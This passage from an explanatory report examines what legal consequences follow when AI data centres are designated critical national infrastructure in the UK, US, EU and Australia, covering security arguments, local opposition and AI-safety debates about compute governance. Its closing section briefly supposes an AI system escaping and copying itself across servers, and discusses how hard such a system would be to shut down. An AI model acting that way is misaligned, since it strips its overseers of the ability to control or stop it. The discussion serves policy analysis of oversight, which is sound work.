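# Legal consequences of designating AI compute as critical national infrastructure

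## What critical-infrastructure status is and which AI data centres have it

Critical infrastructure is what governments call facilities and systems whose loss would seriously harm essential services, the economy or national security. Power grids, waterworks and payment systems have had this status for decades. British officials use the term critical national infrastructure (CNI), which means much the same as "critical infrastructure" in American law. Data centres house the computers that run nearly all digital services. In the past few years, governments have begun to extend the status to data centres, including those that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). The specialised chips for that work, together with the data centres that house and power them, are called AI compute.

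Designation is the official act that confers critical-infrastructure status. It may apply to a whole sector, a company or a single site, and its consequences vary widely. An Australian operator with the status has statutory duties and a regulator. British data centres have had the status as a sector since September 2024 and have so far mainly gained better access to officials. Whether an AI data centre is harder to oppose, inspect or shut down as a result therefore depends on whether it has the status and which kind.

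### The official definitions

The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the government's adviser on physical and personnel security, gives the British definition of critical national infrastructure (CNI) in the frequently asked questions on its *Contact Us* page. CNI means those critical elements of infrastructure whose loss or compromise could either do major harm to essential services (those, such as health care or energy, whose continuity the law protects) or significantly affect national security, defence or the working of the state. These elements can include facilities, networks, processes and the workers who run them.

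As the word "elements" indicates, NPSA treats CNI as a subset of national infrastructure. The lead government department for each sector decides which of the sector's systems belong to that subset, so a sector can appear on the official list while many of its sites have no CNI status. (The page gives the number of sectors as thirteen but lists fourteen, because the data-centre entry is new.) CNI also includes some sites that no essential service depends on but that need protection because they could endanger the public. NPSA gives civil nuclear and chemical sites as examples.

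Congress defined critical infrastructure in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, and later statutes use the same definition. It covers systems and assets, physical or virtual, so vital to the country that their "incapacity or destruction" would debilitate its security, its economy, or public health and safety. The American wording requires something to stop working, but the British definition also includes "compromise", so a theft that interrupts nothing can count.

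Critical infrastructure has no generally agreed definition, according to the *Critical Infrastructure* entry in CIPedia, a glossary hosted by the German research organisation Fraunhofer. National definitions are all based on how a failure would affect everyone else. For data centres, that depends on what the computers inside are doing.

### Sites that host services and sites that train models

In July 2022 two data centres serving a National Health Service (NHS) trust failed in a heatwave. Most clinical IT systems at three hospitals went down, community services also lost theirs, and the trust spent £1.4 million on unplanned technology costs. The UK government's *Data centres*, a policy paper last updated in March 2026, uses the case to show why data centres need regulation. The case is a good example of what the older definitions were meant to cover. A cloud site that hosts hospitals and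 banks is infrastructure in the same way as a substation, because people who have never heard of it suffer within minutes of its failure.

Some sites only train AI models, which means building them by running enormous amounts of data through the chips, often for weeks or months. If the power fails during training, the developer loses time and money and has to restart from the last saved copy, but hospitals and payment systems keep working. Governments worry about other harms at these sites, such as a foreign state copying the model or the model itself doing damage.

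Under the British definition, a data centre used only to train AI models has a weak claim to critical status on the ground of essential services. It has a better claim on the ground of national security, since a rival that copies a leading model has compromised the site even if every machine keeps running. The American definition does not cover theft well, though one could argue that destroying the largest training sites would debilitate the economy. NPSA's allowance for sites that endanger the public would best fit the worry about dangerous AI, but the British government did not rely on it when it designated data centres.

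The distinction between training models and running them for customers depends on how a site is used, which can change. The same chips can do both jobs, and an operator may move a hall from one to the other as demand shifts. Once hospitals rely on a model, the site that runs it hosts a service like any other cloud site. The usual industry categories do not separate the two uses. *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), sorts the buildings into enterprise sites that one organisation runs for itself, co-location sites that rent space to customers, the "hyperscale" sites of the big cloud companies, and AI sites. The first two categories depend on ownership, the third on scale and the last on use, so one building can belong to several.

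### Label, statute and trigger

Critical-infrastructure status can exist in law in three ways, and much confusion about its effects comes from running them together.

A policy label is a statement by a government that it regards something as critical. It affects whom officials brief, whom they respond to first and where they send help, but it does not change anyone's legal rights. A minister can create or withdraw the label by press release, and an operator that ignores it breaks no law.

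A statute imposes duties on operators that meet a legal test. The operator is the company that runs the data centre, and may not be the AI developer that uses it. A regulator can demand information from these operators or fine them, and a court can decide whether a particular company meets the test.

A trigger is a provision in another law that takes effect because a site has critical-infrastructure status. Triggers are easy to miss because they sit in Acts about other subjects, and they can give legal force to what was only a label, even if the label itself doesn't change. In the United States, for example, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 provides for compulsory reporting of serious cyber incidents by companies in critical-infrastructure sectors. The Act builds on a list of sectors in a 2013 presidential policy directive, according to a legal briefing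 on JD Supra. A president set that list as policy without a vote in Congress, and Congress later made legal duties depend on it.

Britain may soon have a law that attaches a legal consequence to critical national infrastructure (CNI) status. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, reported on 3 December that the government will ban critical-infrastructure operators, hospitals, schools and councils from paying ransoms to hackers, in a forthcoming National Security Bill. The effect on data centres depends on how the Bill defines those operators. If it identifies them by their CNI status, a government department's administrative classification will determine who may lawfully pay. If the Bill supplies its own list, CNI status will make no difference to who is banned from paying. Any other supposed consequence of the status can be checked in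 the same way, by finding the relevant provision and seeing whose definition it uses.

### The United Kingdom: a label first, a statute later

On 12 September 2024 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced that the government had classed UK data centres as critical national infrastructure, the first such designation since space and defence in 2015. The government's press release, *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals*, said a dedicated team of senior officials would monitor and anticipate threats and coordinate access to the emergency services in an incident. Data centres would also get priority access to the security agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre. If an attack hit a site holding critical NHS data, the government "would intervene" to ensure contingencies were in place, though the release named no legal power for doing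 so.

Ministers also hoped that the status would deter criminals and reassure investors. In the same release, the government welcomed a proposed £3.75 billion data centre in Hertfordshire, whose planning application was before the local council. The designation covers both the physical data centres and the cloud operators that use them, according to a note to editors that names Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The release does not mention artificial intelligence. Its examples are phone photographs, patient records and financial data, all of which a service-hosting site holds.

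The government made the designation administratively, without legislation, and the law firm CMS told clients in *Data Centres officially designated as "Critical National Infrastructure"* that the status would bring no immediate legislative change. Eighteen months after the announcement, the UK government's policy paper recorded that data centres had CNI status but were subject to no minimum requirements for cyber security or operational resilience. Cloud providers already had some duties under the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018, but those duties concern the cloud service and predate the designation.

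The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would amend the 2018 regulations to make data centres an essential service. Their operators would then have to manage security risks and report serious incidents to Ofcom, the communications regulator. The Bill has its own test, which a site could pass even without the 2024 designation of data centres as critical. The law firm Gowling WLG describes the Bill as bringing that designation "to life", which is a fair description of the politics.

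The Bill as introduced defines a "data centre service" as the provision of a structure with an area for housing, connecting and operating IT equipment, plus supporting infrastructure such as power supply or cooling. The law would apply from a rated IT load (the maximum electrical power available to the IT equipment) of 1 megawatt. The threshold is 10 megawatts for a site that a business owns or manages solely to supply its own IT services, which the Bill calls an enterprise basis. A minister told the Commons committee in February 2026 that the thresholds are meant to capture the data centres whose disruption could have the greatest impact (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate*, 2026). Power is a rough proxy for that impact, because the thresholds don't distinguish between power used for training and power used for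 hospital records.

Training sites therefore come within the Bill by one of two routes. If an AI developer rents a 40-megawatt hall from a co-location company, the landlord provides the data centre service, so the 1-megawatt threshold applies and the duties fall on the landlord. If the developer builds the same hall for its own training runs, the site is an enterprise data centre, the threshold is 10 megawatts, and the duties fall on the developer as operator. A 6-megawatt cluster would therefore be covered in rented space but not in the developer's own building. If the developer began to sell access to its models from that building, it could hardly claim that the site's sole purpose was to serve its own business, so the 1-megawatt threshold would probably apply. These figures are small compared with current plans. The government's AI Growth Zones can each support more than 500 megawatts,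 according to Clark and colleagues, while the country's total data-centre capacity is about 2 gigawatts.

The Bill exempts data centres run by the intelligence agencies, and commercial services for the government to the extent that they handle material classified as secret or top secret. A company that trained AI models on such material for the state would be exempt for that part of its work.

None of this is in force. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026 and that the Lords will take the Bill up again on 7 December. After Royal Assent, ministers must still make secondary legislation to bring the data-centre provisions into effect. For now, a British site that only trains models has at most the critical-infrastructure label, and nobody has said publicly whether the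 lead department counts such sites among the critical elements of the sector.

### The United States: sixteen sectors and no place for data centres

American policy divides critical infrastructure into sixteen sectors, including energy, water, communications and information technology, and gives each a lead federal agency. Neither data centres nor AI has its own sector. The list dates from Presidential Policy Directive 21 (PPD-21) of 2013, which President Biden replaced on 30 April 2024 with a memorandum, NSM-22. Crowell & Moring's *Changes to Critical Infrastructure Requirements* notes that the memorandum kept the same sixteen sectors. The Secretary of Homeland Security coordinates the system through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to the Congressional Research Service (2024).

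Like the British designation, this is for most purposes a label, though on a larger scale. The lead agencies work with their sectors but do not regulate them. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, NSM-22 acknowledged that voluntary approaches had not worked well enough and that mandatory minimum requirements were necessary. The law firm Freshfields described the memorandum as a step towards such requirements in *New Federal Policy Creates Path Forward for Mandatory Requirements* (2024). But a presidential memorandum instructs federal agencies, which still need authority from Congress to bind companies. The memorandum's future is also in doubt. President Trump ordered a review of critical-infrastructure policy in March 2025, and Crowell & Moring could not say whether the memorandum's requirements would survive the change of administration. The sectors have remained in place so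 far. In *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, Johnson (2026) still counted sixteen in August.

A data centre can enter this system through another sector, usually information technology, or through the banks and utilities that depend on it. Johnson lists the benefits as incident response, security software, access to federal monitoring systems and tailored threat intelligence, often free of charge. The system sets no megawatt threshold and does not exclude data centres that companies run for their own use. It is unclear whether a training site belongs to the information technology sector, but this matters little until something, such as the incident-reporting Act, requires an answer.

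Americans for Responsible Innovation, the nonprofit whose proposal prompted Johnson's article, wants a new AI sector led by CISA. The sector would consist of organisations and facilities whose primary purpose is to develop, train, deploy or operate AI systems, and would include data centres, chips and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The proposal names training sites explicitly, which no other scheme considered here does. Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, who wrote it, argue that so many services now rely on a handful of models that one attack could cascade across several sectors. That argument is about models in use, and it applies to training sites only indirectly, because the next models come from there. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official whom Johnson interviewed, expects frontier models to get critical-infrastructure status eventually, through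 a new sector or an existing one. Hayden also said that the space and cloud industries have asked for the same thing, and predicted that agencies would fight over which one leads.

A new sector might not carry all the legal consequences of the existing ones. The 2022 reporting Act refers to PPD-21 by name, so lawyers could dispute whether the Act covers a sector that first appears in a later document.

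In August 2026 the White House also revised its National Security Science and Technology Strategy, giving less prominence to data storage and data centres. TechRadar reported this under the headline *The White House says it no longer considers data storage and data centres "critical" technology*. But the strategy covers technologies the government wants to promote and protect, which is a separate list from the sixteen critical-infrastructure sectors, and the revision removed no facility from those sectors.

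### The European Union and Australia: statutes from the start

The European Union adopted two directives in 2022, which member states must implement through national law. NIS2, the directive on network and information security, applies to listed types of company, including data centre service providers and cloud providers, that broadly have at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover. A company that meets these criteria has the directive's duties without needing to be designated.

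The preamble to NIS2 says that the term "data centre service" should not apply to in-house corporate data centres that a company owns and operates for its own purposes. The directive therefore covers a landlord that rents halls to an AI developer, whatever the developer does there, but not a developer that trains models in its own building, at least with respect to the data centre. The British Bill is otherwise similar to NIS2, but it covers more private sites because of its 10-megawatt rule for enterprise data centres.

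The companion Critical Entities Resilience Directive, which covers physical and other threats, does use designation, with each member state identifying its critical entities individually. The directive's definition of critical infrastructure, as reproduced by CIPedia, covers an asset, facility or system "necessary for the provision of an essential service", which a training-only site is unlikely to meet. For data centres, designation takes effect mainly through NIS2. The directive exempts digital infrastructure from most of its own duties to avoid overlap with NIS2, but NIS2 applies to every entity identified under the directive, whatever its size, and puts it in the more strictly supervised of its two classes.

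Both directives require national parliaments to pass implementing laws, and some have been slow. The deadline for NIS2 was October 2024, but Ireland's Cabinet approved publication of its implementing Bill only this year, according to Irish Legal News' *National Cyber Security Bill 2026 published*.

Australia sets out the status in the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, which Parliament widened in 2021. The Act names eleven sectors, including "data storage or processing". Its main duties apply to particular assets within a sector, and whether a data centre is one of them depends on its customers. It qualifies if its operator uses it wholly or primarily to sell storage or processing to a government body, or to handle business-critical data for a company responsible for other critical infrastructure. The operator must also know that it serves such a customer. A cloud site full of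 hospital and bank records meets this test, but a site that only trains models for an AI company does not, however large it is. The minister can also declare an individual asset critical, on grounds that include national security, so a training site could still be covered.

A government can get the same result without using the term "critical infrastructure". Lee (2026) reports in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* that Singapore passed a law in October 2026 under which about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need a licence as "foundational digital infrastructure", and that the regulator can fine companies up to S$1 million or 10 per cent of their Singapore turnover.

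| Jurisdiction | Instrument | What it covers | Does the status bind anyone? | A site that only trains AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Ministerial announcement, September 2024 | Data centres and the cloud operators that use them | No | Unclear; the announcement draws no line by use |
| United Kingdom | Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (not yet law) | Data centres from 1 MW, or from 10 MW if in-house | Yes, the operator, once in force | Covered above the threshold |
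| United States | Presidential policy (PPD-21, then NSM-22) | Sixteen sectors, none of them for data centres or AI | Not by itself; the 2022 incident-reporting Act builds on the list | Only through another sector, usually information technology |
| European Union | NIS2 Directive | Data centre and cloud providers above a size limit | Yes, through national law | Covered if a provider rents it out, not if in-house |
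| European Union | Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Entities that each member state identifies | Few direct duties for data centres, but it triggers NIS2 | Unlikely to qualify |
| Australia | Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 | Data sites serving government or other critical infrastructure | Yes, the operator | Outside, unless the minister declares it |

The tests also differ in how they treat a change in a site's ownership or use. An Australian data centre can gain or lose the status because its main customer has left, even if the building stays the same. Under the British Bill, the same site would remain covered as long as its power supply stayed above the threshold. Neither law's data-centre provisions place the duties on an AI developer that only rents the space, although that developer decides what the chips compute.

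## The arguments over security, growth and democratic control

Ministers, security agencies, data-centre operators and trade bodies generally support critical status for data centres. Residents' groups, environmental organisations, civil-liberties lawyers and some local councillors oppose it, or object to how developers use it. Both sides have become involved in one project, a data centre beside the Hertfordshire town of Potters Bar. The UK government welcomed the project when it announced the designation, in a release that also quoted an executive of the American operator Equinix praising the new status. Equinix bought the site in October 2025. Peeroo and Wolf (2026), in *Responsible Data-Centre Siting*, found that 62 per cent of the town's adults opposed the building and 8 per cent supported it.

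### Why supporters want the status

Supporters of designation point to how much already depends on data centres. In *The era of cat videos has ended*, a post for the trade body techUK, Spencer Lamb of the operator Kao Data complained that the public thinks data centres are for hosting cat videos. Lamb wrote that Kao's customers in Harlow search for cancer drugs and warn African communities of approaching locusts. Bruce Owen of Equinix compared digital infrastructure to water, gas and electricity. According to the UK government's policy paper, 28 per cent of British businesses, and 62 per cent of large ones, rely on data-centre services. Ten operators earn 80 per cent of the industry's revenue and control two-thirds of its live capacity, so trouble at one company can affect many customers at once.

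The fullest official version of the security case is *Protecting and enhancing the security and resilience of UK data infrastructure* (2023), a consultation by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology under the last Conservative government. It described data centres as an attractive target for anyone who wants to steal data or disrupt the economy. An attacker might hack a site, break in, use an insider or gain influence over the company that owns it.

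DSIT also explained why it did not trust the market to deal with these threats. When a site fails, the operator loses revenue and perhaps some customers. Patients and shoppers lose too, but they have no contract with the operator and cannot pay it to be more careful. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore spend less on resilience than the country would want. A co-location landlord, for example, may install only the protection its tenants ask for, and tenants have little reason to consider other people's supply chains. An operator may also see no point in preparing for severe events that it classes as "force majeure", for which it has no liability. Failures too small to matter to any single operator can also add up to serious national harm.

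The evidence behind this was modest. The security agencies had examined a sample of data centres, partly through voluntary audits, and found generally high standards with some gaps and inconsistencies. DSIT admitted that its data were patchy and blamed this largely on the lack of a legal duty to report. Where it could not estimate how likely a disaster was, it invoked the precautionary principle and treated one as likely enough to need action.

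The market argument is a good one, but it supports legal duties rather than designation alone. An operator that spends too little because it bears only part of the loss will have the same incentives after a minister calls its industry critical. DSIT therefore mainly proposed a regulator with statutory powers, and planned to "explore" critical status alongside it. The status came first, and the duties are still not in force. The argument also applies to some sites more than others. DSIT was concerned with data centres that serve third parties, whereas an AI developer that trains models in its own building bears most of the loss from a power failure, so it already has good reason to prevent one. Its incentives are weaker where the harm would fall on others, as it might if someone stole a dangerous model.

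Ministers also promised growth. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, called the Hertfordshire plan "a vote of confidence", and ABC News' *As data center industry booms, an English village becomes a battleground* reported that the government had adopted the label to give businesses the confidence to invest. But Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, announced £8 billion of British investment the day before the designation, according to Capacity Media's *Data centres gain protected status in UK as ‘Critical National Infrastructure’*, and the Hertfordshire developer had already applied for planning permission. Companies may have expected the designation, since Owen said that Equinix had played an important role in the consultation, but neither investment shows that the status attracted money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

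It is also unclear what investors were supposed to become more certain about. Better access to the security agencies is useful, but it seems a minor consideration in deciding whether to spend £4 billion. Lamb hoped the designation would teach local authorities the value of data centres and perhaps lead to a national framework setting out where companies could build them. According to Foxglove's *Data centres National Policy Statement and environmental impact* (2026), a letter from campaign groups to the Technology Secretary, the industry has since pressed ministers to treat data centres as nationally significant infrastructure projects, which ministers decide instead of councils. Opponents fear that data centres will get planning permission more easily, which may be the certainty that supporters are promising investors.

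### Attacks on data centres

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike landed close enough to a third, in Bahrain, to damage it. Iran was retaliating for the American and Israeli campaign against it. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reported that the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider. The strikes disrupted about 60 AWS services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported outages in banking, payments and delivery apps across the region.

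Iran's Revolutionary Guards then named Microsoft, Apple, Google and Meta as targets, and reports of another strike on Amazon in Bahrain emerged a day later, according to Verdict's *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*. In July the Guards said they had hit Amazon's main Bahrain hub with cruise missiles, according to Iranian state-linked media cited in TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). By mid-September AWS had given up on recovering data held only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three UAE zones (groups of data centres meant to fail independently of one another). Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) adds that most customers had moved elsewhere before the losses became permanent, using backups where they had them.

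These strikes are strong evidence for two of the supporters' claims, because ordinary services stopped when the data centres did and a hostile state deliberately targeted them. According to Kahn, Iran's Fars News Agency said the attackers had chosen the Bahrain site to learn what part such centres played in the enemy's military and intelligence work. AWS would not comment on that. The US military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence functions. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London who had talked to senior officials in many countries about such risks, told Kahn that "basically no one is thinking about these risks in a systematic way".

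The strikes are much weaker evidence that critical status would have helped. Most data centres have fences, cameras and guards to stop people on the ground, but an attacker can take one offline from the air by destroying its cooling equipment. The damage in Bahrain was more than Amazon's redundancy could absorb, and customers with copies of their data elsewhere fared best. Critical status could require such copies only if it were written into law rather than adopted as a policy label. Opponents can also cite the Gulf strikes to argue that people living beside a data centre have good reason to ask whether its customers include an army.

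In the best-documented American case, prosecutors allege that a 23-year-old man entered a fenced electrical substation in Mesa, Arizona, early on 21 June 2026 and set off a home-made bomb on a circuit breaker. *Mesa Man Indicted in SRP Substation Bombing That Caused $148K in Damage* (Phoenix Focal, 2026) and *Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation* (Rossmann, 2026) both report that the substation supplies a nearby data centre. The blast severely burned the man, who called the emergency services himself. A grand jury has indicted him on charges of arson, burglary, weapons offences and criminal damage, and the trial is provisionally set for March 2027. Prosecutors have not publicly given a motive, so it is too early to count this as an attack on a data centre, let alone as the work of a campaigner. The case does show that someone could disable a data centre without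 entering it, by attacking the power grid, which has had critical status for decades.

The British failures that ministers cite were accidents rather than attacks. Heat brought down the NHS data centres in 2022. In the 2024 CrowdStrike incident, which Kyle mentioned when announcing the designation, a faulty update to security software crashed computers around the world and disrupted 60 per cent of GP practices, but it did not damage data centre buildings. Ministers also said the designation would deter cyber criminals, without explaining how.

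### Why opponents object

Opponents say that governments created this status to keep water and electricity running, and are now using it to support private companies' building projects. When Equinix took over the Potters Bar scheme, Hertsmere Borough Council's *Hertsmere welcomes Equinix UK* quoted the council leader, Jeremy Newmark, welcoming "this new piece of Critical National Infrastructure". The site was then farmland with outline planning permission. The government had designated a sector, not individual sites, so Newmark claimed more for this one than the designation had given it.

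The countryside charity CPRE Hertfordshire, in *Data centres – what is the environmental impact, and is Hertfordshire the right place?* (2026), reports concern that councils may grant permission "too readily" because data centres are critical national infrastructure. It identifies no decision that depended on this status, and its examples are of developers who allegedly understated their environmental impact. CPRE accepts that data centres are essential to modern life, but questions how many the country needs and whether they need to be in Hertfordshire. The usual reason for building near London is speed, but siting a data centre in the north of Britain adds a delay of only two or three milliseconds, which matters to few users other than some financial traders.

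Local officials disagree among themselves. Elsewhere in the county, ministers overruled the district council and approved a 96-megawatt data centre at Abbots Langley. Councillor Giles-Medhurst told MyNewsMag that there was "little gain for the village" beyond a country park and some low-level jobs, and regretted that the council had spent more than £100,000 defending its refusal. The developer, Greystoke, says the project will attract more than £1 billion of investment.

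Peeroo and Wolf give the most careful account of what residents think. The polling company Survation telephoned a representative sample of 204 Potters Bar adults in June 2026, and the researchers then interviewed 18 residents, experts and others at length. Four in five respondents felt that developers and decision-makers gave their views little or no consideration, and 61 per cent said none at all. Three-quarters expected no local benefits. The small sample means the figures could be out by about seven percentage points, but opponents outnumbered supporters by nearly eight to one, so this hardly matters. The pollsters asked whether people wanted the building, not whether they objected to its critical status. Some interviewees did object to the status, but the poll does not measure how many residents agree with them.

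Most American opponents of data centres would also presumably object just as much to one without critical status. *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* (Teirstein and Yoder, 2026) reports that about 70 per cent of Americans, and 75 per cent of Democrats, oppose the construction of AI data centres in their area. The campaigners whom Engelfried (2026) interviewed for *The data center backlash that's uniting America* talk about electricity bills, water and the speed of construction. Seth Gladstone of Food & Water Watch, which backed a proposed moratorium in New York, wants to "press the pause button". Michél Legendre of the Dogwood Alliance, a forest-protection group, said that new proposals had come so fast that established organisations were unprepared and residents had to do the first organising themselves.

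The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) directly criticises the designation of data centres as critical infrastructure. Writing for the ACLU in *Your Questions Answered*, John (2026) argues that developers push data centres on communities without their consent, often after officials have signed non-disclosure agreements. John adds that many states have designated data centres as critical infrastructure, and that prosecutors there can pursue domestic terrorism charges against protesters. These state designations are separate from the federal list of sixteen sectors. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats to local officials and arrests of residents at public meetings. The ACLU wants public hearings and a ban on the non-disclosure agreements, so that people can debate a project before it is decided.

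Opponents also complain that the public cannot check whether a particular site is critical. A waterworks supplies a known town, but the Abbots Langley developer promoted its scheme in a video that did not specify which companies might use it. One of Peeroo and Wolf's interviewees said that communities "don't even really know" which economic actor they are inviting. Lamb concedes that the industry has kept its buildings, workloads and customers secret "by design" and is partly to blame for the public's misunderstanding. Some of that secrecy is sensible, since a public list of which halls hold which hospital's records would help an attacker. But a developer that wants credit for serving hospitals should have to show somebody that it will serve them.

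### Whether commercial AI is critical

The two sides disagree most about AI. One Potters Bar interviewee contrasted maintaining patient records with "a chatbot that is used for fun", and objected that officials put both "in one box as equally socially useful". Other participants similarly said that designating every data centre hid the difference between public services and the commercial expansion of cloud computing and generative AI, though they did not necessarily deny that the systems behind those services were critical.

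Supporters can reply that nobody can apply this distinction to a whole building. The same hall may run a hospital's appointment system and a chatbot, and its landlord may not know which chips are running which. Commercial AI can also become critical once enough services rely on it, which is the argument for making AI a separate critical infrastructure sector in the United States. The US military's use of Claude shows how closely a commercial product can be tied to national security.

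Despite the difficulty with the building, a law can still distinguish between data centres. Australia's does so according to who their main customers are, which is roughly the distinction the residents want. Designating the whole sector is simpler, but it gives the same legal status as a waterworks to sites that may do nothing comparable.

Much of the disagreement comes from using "critical" to mean "valuable". The official definition depends on the harm that the loss or compromise of infrastructure would cause. A new data centre may bring investment and computing capacity, but those benefits don't make it critical, and nobody relies on it before it is built. The better argument for new sites is that they would provide spare capacity if others failed. Lamb points out that almost 90 per cent of British data centres are in and around west London and Slough, which he considers unwise. That concentration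 is a reason to build in places like Stockport, where Kao is building, but it gives little support to another large site on the edge of London.

### Common ground and the questions left open

No one named here argues against protecting hospital systems, and each side has accepted part of the other's case. Lamb celebrated the designation but warned that it must not lead to the loss of green belt land, the protected countryside around cities. The government has said that there should be no "blank cheque for Big Tech" and that developers must plan for clean power and responsible water use. Foxglove's co-executive director, Rosa Curling, welcomed those words but said that without urgent action the public would still suffer the environmental and social harm. Both sides also want enforceable obligations on operators, though of different kinds. DSIT wanted a regulator to set minimum security standards,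 while Peeroo and Wolf recommend independent public scrutiny and making developers' promises to local people binding.

They part on several questions of fact:

- Does critical status give operators any protection that they would not otherwise have, and what must they do in return?
- When a government approves a data centre against local wishes, does the status affect the outcome, or would the project have gone ahead anyway?
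- Does the status allow companies or officials to withhold information that the public could otherwise obtain?
- Do people who protest at a data centre face heavier charges because of the status?

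## The AI-safety arguments, which point both ways

People who worry about dangerous AI think a government may one day need to inspect, slow or stop the development of AI, and that data centres are one of the few places where it could. Designating data centres as critical infrastructure might make such intervention harder or easier, and there are serious arguments for both.

### Why data centres are a point of control

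A government can count, guard or disconnect the chips used to produce an AI model, whereas anyone who holds the model's files can copy them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips as the main physical form of AI development. If a government can account for nearly all chips and verify that they are being used for something harmless, it can be confident that nobody is building a dangerous model in secret.

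Training an AI model is easier to control than running one. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train but only a handful to run. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and a few factories make almost all new AI chips. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, wants governments to keep open the option of a halt. Under a halt, states would ban training runs above a set amount of computing. To enforce the ban, they would move all sizeable clusters of chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that lets people train powerful models with less computing. Existing models could go on running. If states did not trust the monitoring,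 they might as a last resort disconnect the chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm that the power was off.

Other proposals rely on the same facts. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls for a worldwide "Compute Pause Button", which would deny developers the chips for a dangerous training run before it started. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats access to chips as a key lever, but it lists basic questions that still need answers, including where the largest AI data centres are and whether AI computing differs substantially from other computing at the data-centre level. The second question matters here because the case for critical status rests largely on non-AI computing.

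Compute may not remain an effective point of control over AI. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing, and Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Developers are also learning to spread one training run over many small sites, and militaries may refuse to let anyone count the chips at their sites. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that nobody can build frontier AI without frontier chips, but argues that further controls would give hostile countries more reason to develop their own computing industries.

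A dangerous model is much harder to stop at the data centre once it exists. Barnett cites a RAND report on what governments could try if an AI system escaped and copied itself from server to server. The options include high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, which would disrupt electronics on the ground, and trying to shut down the internet worldwide. Even those might fail, since some data centres are shielded against such pulses. A power to switch off data centres is therefore most useful before or during training, when the fewest people outside the company depend on the site.

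### Critical status as a shield

Nobody appears to have argued in print that critical-infrastructure status would protect dangerous AI from the state, so one has to reconstruct the argument from the law and from what supporters want the status to do.

Supporters of designation want AI data centres to keep running. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) says that "continuity of compute", meaning that AI data centres keep working through attacks and accidents, is now critically important to the country. It adds that without a designation, no federal agency is responsible for leading the response when someone targets them. In Britain, the minister who opened the Lords debate on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill said that the existing regulations were there "to keep lights on" and the taps running, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief. Under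 a law with that aim, a shutdown counts as a failure, so operators will install spare generators, second network links and copies at other sites, each of which also makes a data centre harder to switch off from outside.

Designation may also increase reliance on AI compute. Hospitals and banks may be readier to move their systems into buildings that the government calls critical and promises to defend. Barnett makes the closest argument to this, though he doesn't mention critical status. He writes that as AI becomes part of the economy, the armed forces and daily life, the most visible drawbacks of restraint will grow, and investors will commit large sums on the assumption that progress continues. He classes this dependence as difficult to reverse. It would grow without any designation, so critical status might at most speed it up.

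The British proposal for a last-resort power would let a minister order a data centre or an AI system shut down in an emergency. Once a data centre is designated as critical infrastructure, a minister who shut it down would be causing the kind of harm that the designation exists to prevent. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) counts large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services as a catastrophic risk. The operator's lawyers would argue that switching off a large cloud site could cause such disruption, and they would be right.

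Finally, people who protect infrastructure think of anyone who interrupts it as an enemy. When the Commons debated the Bill on 16 June 2026, the last-resort clause was on the order paper, and several MPs warned about a different kind of kill switch, hidden in Chinese-made devices. The chair of the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy said that Norway and Denmark had found them in hundreds of imported buses, according to the UK Parliament transcript. The MPs had foreign states in mind, not British ministers. But a security regulator would have good professional reasons to dislike a switch that ministers can use, because a hacker might find it too.

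Continuity duties limit the government less than they appear to, because a law that requires a company to keep its site running does not stop a minister from ordering it to shut down. Inspectors still enter Britain's civil nuclear sites, which have critical status, and one of Barnett's suggestions for AI is resident inspectors on the model of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Resilience rules can even make a government shutdown easier. If the law made everyone keep copies of their data elsewhere, as the customers who fared better in the Gulf had done, shutting one site would cause less disruption.

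The strongest part of the argument that critical status makes AI work harder to stop is that other services rely on the site, and this depends on what the site hosts. A data centre that only trains models has hardly any protection from a shutdown order on this ground. One that also hosts hospital records has a good deal, unless officials can stop the training without disrupting the records. The argument would look mistaken if a government ordered a critical data centre to stop some AI work and neither the operator nor a court treated the site's status as a reason against the order. An operator citing its continuity duties to resist a safety order would support it. No case of either kind has come to light.

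### Critical status as a lever

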